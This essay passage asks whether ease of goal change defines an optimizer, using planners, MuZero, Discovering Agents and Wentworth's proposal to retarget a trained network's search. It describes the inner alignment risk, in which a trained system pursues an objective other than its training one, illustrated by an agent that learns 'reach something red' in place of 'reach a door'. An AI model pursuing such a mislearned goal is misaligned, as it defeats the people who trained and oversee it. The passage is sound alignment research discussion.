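Defining an optimizer as anything retargetable would give strange results, though. A robot that ignores its settings and picks one of the three rooms at random is trivially retargetable from A to B or C. It always has a two in three chance of picking B or C, so it never prefers A and there is no preference to reverse. A robot that always delivers to A isn't retargetable, even if it can get past every obstacle on the way.

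### The objection from planning

The history of planners suggests an argument against using ease of goal change as the definition:

1. A new task usually needs a new domain model.
2. The domain model is a larger part of the work than the goal.
3. Swapping the goal therefore doesn't carry a system to new tasks, so it is a poor test of whether something is an optimizer.

Whether a new task usually needs a new model depends on how one counts tasks. A warehouse robot can do thousands of tasks with one model if every parcel counts as a task, but the General Problem Solver needed new material for every task if logic and trigonometry count as one each. The claim that new tasks usually need new models also risks being circular, because a domain model more or less defines a kind of task. The claim is weakest for language models, which often already contain enough information about the new task.

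The model is usually larger than the goal, but there are exceptions, such as the parcel problem with twenty destinations. Short goals can also be hard to write, as Remote Agent's were. The argument doesn't depend on the model being larger, though. If `move` lacks a precondition about locks, the robot ends up at a locked door whether the missing text is three words long or three hundred. The size of the model affects how much work a new task takes, but not whether changing the goal is enough.

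The conclusion is right about tasks the model doesn't cover, but it doesn't contradict any of the definitions above, since none of them requires a system to take on every task. Turner and Tadepalli, for instance, only shuffle utilities among outcomes in a fixed environment. The objection does refute the popular idea that a fixed system can do anything once someone changes its goal.

### Keeping, limiting or replacing the definition

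One answer is to keep ease of goal change as the definition but apply it only to other goals in the same environment. Retargeting within one environment can still be useful. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that even a system with a single final target can use retargetable search if it breaks its problem into subproblems. When GPS has to get the boat back before it can send more people across, it applies the same methods to a new goal. But every such subgoal belongs to the domain model that GPS already has. The drawback of this answer is that a parcel robot with three possible destinations meets the definition, and a prospective user learns very little from knowing that it does.

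Another option is to treat retargetability as a matter of degree, relative to a domain. The parcel robot is then fully retargetable across the 4,095 goals its model can express, but not at all for goals about the colours of doors. Flint would probably accept this, since he warns against expecting the question "is X an optimizer?" to always have an answer. However, we could then no longer draw a line between optimizers and everything else, and it would be hard to compare systems whose domains differ.

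How easily a system can be retargeted can depend heavily on what it has learned. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and swords from a series of rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never left the first room, so no reassignment of rewards could send it to another. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and learns to fetch a key from the first. Swapping the rewards for keys and swords would make it learn to leave that room and fetch a sword instead. The same change to the goal has different effects because the second algorithm explores the environment better. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

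They also attribute retargetability to the training process, not to the trained policy. This suggests a broader definition that counts whatever builds the model as part of the optimizer. A planner and its engineers can take on almost any task, as can a training process with enough data. But a bottle cap and its designer would also count as an optimizer, as would practically every other manufactured object with its designer. The time to retarget a planner would become the time its engineers need, which can be months.

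A narrower version counts the model-builder only if it is part of the running system, as in the ARC-AGI-3 agents that write and revise their own programs. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* argues for something similar, that agency is optimization plus learning, because an agent can steer any of a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without the learning requirement, the reviewer argues, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions than AI risks do.

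The remaining answer is to define the concept by another property. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The chance of getting it is:

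- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time. The two figures swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should set off to the left. The mouse is an agent if it learns about the ice and sets off to the left, but not if it always runs right, even though running right used to be optimal.

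This test changes the domain and keeps the goal fixed, so it fits the objection from planning much better than retargetability does. It is also harder to pass. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) includes an algorithm that recovers cause-and-effect probabilities from how an optimal agent's decisions change under interventions, which suggests that an agent can't adapt widely without the world model that takes so much work to supply. The test defines only agents, so we would still need another term for what a ball does when it rolls to the bottom of a valley.

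### A thermostat, some planners and a new employee

The table shows the results of applying four of these tests to six systems. The verdicts on thermostats, people and trained policies in general come from Kenton and colleagues, and those on planning algorithms and people come from Hubinger and colleagues. The other entries come from applying their definitions, and Flint's, as written.

| System | Converges despite disturbances | Searches for what scores well on an explicit objective | A small edit gives it a new goal | Adapts if its actions have new effects |
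|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, with heater and room | yes | no | yes, but only another temperature | no |
| Route finder | if a driver follows it and it replans | yes | yes, another destination | once the map is up to date |
| GPS | if someone carries out its plans and it replans | yes | yes, within one task environment | after someone rewrites the operators |
| PDDL planner | if a robot carries out its plans and it replans | yes | yes, within one domain model | after someone edits the domain file |
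| MuZero, trained | yes, in its own game | yes, though the objective is learned | no known one | no, unless training continues |
| Person with a new job | yes | yes | often, by instruction | yes |

Ease of changing the goal can't be the whole definition of an optimizer, because it would include a thermostat and exclude MuZero, which is the wrong result for almost any purpose. A thermostat's goal is easy to change because someone fitted a dial, whereas MuZero's objective is spread over its predictions of reward, its estimates of future value and its preferences among moves, so there isn't one place to change it.

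The last column shows an ambiguity in what counts as informing a system. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed about a change, and informing them takes only ordinary language. One can also inform a planner about locks by editing its domain file. The planner is an agent if this edit counts as telling it something, but not if it counts as rebuilding it. McCarthy's distinction between adding a sentence and performing brain surgery would be a reasonable place to draw the line.

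When the new employee agrees to ship books abroad, it isn't obvious whose goal has changed, because the employee may still mainly want to pay the rent. Wentworth thinks hardwiring a person's search to one target would work but would produce someone single-minded and quite unlike a normal human. Shah expected it wouldn't work.

### A goal can only mention what the model represents

In a planner, a goal is a condition on states of the model, so a goal can't be true in one situation and false in another if both correspond to the same state. The parcel robot's model has the same state for a building with a red door and one with a blue door, so none of its 4,095 goals is true of one and false of the other. Turner and Tadepalli's permutations don't help, because they only reassign utilities among outcomes already on the list.

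Adding one true-or-false fact, that the door is red, doubles the number of states to 24 and raises the number of possible goals to 16,777,215. Most of these goals are useless, and some still need a painting action. But a small extension to the model can add far more goals than any edit to the goal line.

A model can also distinguish two situations without having a term for the difference. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gives the example of a low-level physical model of a forest. It contains everything there is to know about the trees, but someone who wants to specify a tree still has to work out which arrangements in the model are trees. A goal about trees can be expressed in that model's terms, but it would be laborious to write.

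Changing the model can even change what satisfies the goal while the goal's text stays the same. Suppose an engineer rewrites the parcel robot's model so that a carried parcel has a location, as objects in the PDDL manual's briefcase do. The goal is still `(at parcel A)`, but it now becomes true as soon as the robot walks into A with the parcel in its gripper. The engine therefore returns a five-step plan in which the robot never puts the parcel down.

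### A small edit can be hard to find

Flint describes a robot that pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley. Flipping the sign of a critical calculation could make it push the ball to the top instead, but many other changes that small would just stop the robot working. Whoever wrote the program knows which changes do which. Anyone else could struggle to find the right edit, however small, because a program of a million bits has about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ different edits that flip exactly twenty of them.

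Another problem with trial and error is that changing almost anything in a system changes what it brings about. Kenton and colleagues make this point about using Flint's test to identify the part of a system that makes decisions. Suppose someone shifts the vase robot's camera slightly, and the robot reliably puts the vase ten centimetres to the left of where it used to. The robot still converges despite disturbances, but on a different target, so it passes the test for retargeting. Yet the location stored in its memory registers hasn't changed, and a planning researcher would say that the robot has the old goal and a wrong model.

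In a hand-written search, the goal is easy to locate. *Searching for Search* gives the examples of A*, where the goal is a coordinate that the heuristic uses, and Monte Carlo tree search, where it is an evaluation function. When a neural network has learned to search, nobody yet knows what form the goal takes or how it connects to the rest of the search.

Existing tools for reading concepts from a network can mislead people. Researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect chess concepts such as "king safety" in AlphaZero's internal activity. *Searching for Search* points out that a successful probe might instead be detecting something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board.

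Hubinger and colleagues give an example where the confusion would matter. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. Its goal could be "reach a door" or "reach something red", and it would behave the same in those mazes either way. The difference shows only when it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. Someone editing the agent's goal could also confuse the two, and connect its search to redness while believing they had found its concept of a door.

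Ease of changing the goal involves two properties. The first is whether a small edit exists that would give the system the desired goal, which depends only on the system. The second is whether anyone can find that edit, which also depends on their tools and knowledge. A planner with a labelled goal line has both properties. Better tools could make it possible to find such an edit in a neural network even though its weights haven't changed.

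### Retargeting a trained system

Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* depends on the system's vocabulary of concepts and on finding the edit. For the vocabulary, he relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes as his conjecture that many kinds of minds and learning systems arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. The closer a system's concepts are to human ones, the less work it takes to specify a target. If the hypothesis holds, a powerful system will have concepts for doors and colours without anyone adding them. It is less clear that the system will have one for human values, and Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express.

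Retargeting is also hard to time. Wentworth expects that people would have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, even when its search is only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from emerging first. But a commenter on his post points out that a young system may not yet have learned the concepts people want it to pursue. Early in training, then, there may be a search to redirect but no suitable target for it. Later, as the system keeps learning, the concepts that define the target can shift, as the parcel's location did. Wentworth allows for such shifts and wants a system competent enough to cope with them, since otherwise the target "may fall apart".

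To make the edit, someone must find the right search and the right place in it. The system may call the same search process repeatedly for subproblems, and Wentworth wants to replace only the goal of the outermost call. In GPS, this would be the top-goal entry on the specification sheet. Someone who overwrote a subgoal by mistake could end up with a system that pursues only a subgoal, such as fetching the boat.

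Shah asked why training wouldn't already have hardcoded a concept of reward in that position if a fixed goal there did no harm. Wentworth explained that the system needs to call the search with new subproblems as it runs. Shah then accepted the design as plausible for a learned program, though he wasn't sure where its concepts would be.

Shah also doubted that most of a system's skill would come from search. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might generate ten good plans and pick the best, in which case most of its skill lies in generating them. If it generates ten ways to get a parcel to A, and someone changes only the goal used in the final choice to B, it will pick whichever of those ten is best for B.

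He also preferred methods that still partly work with poor tools. In *debate*, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, one system could support its case with partial evidence about the other's internal activity. Retargeting can't use such evidence, because someone who knows only roughly where the goal is can't replace it.

Wentworth presents the proposal as a baseline rather than a finished plan. It would eliminate the *inner alignment problem*, the risk that a trained system pursues a different objective from the one used to train it. People would still have to choose the right target, and he doesn't consider the proposal robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. If either of his assumptions fails, he argues, many rival proposals would also have problems, or the system might not be very dangerous.

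Another commenter suggested using the same tools without any rewiring. If researchers could detect the search and read its target, they could keep restarting training with different settings until the target was right. That would be expensive for a large model, although the target might become readable before each training run finished.
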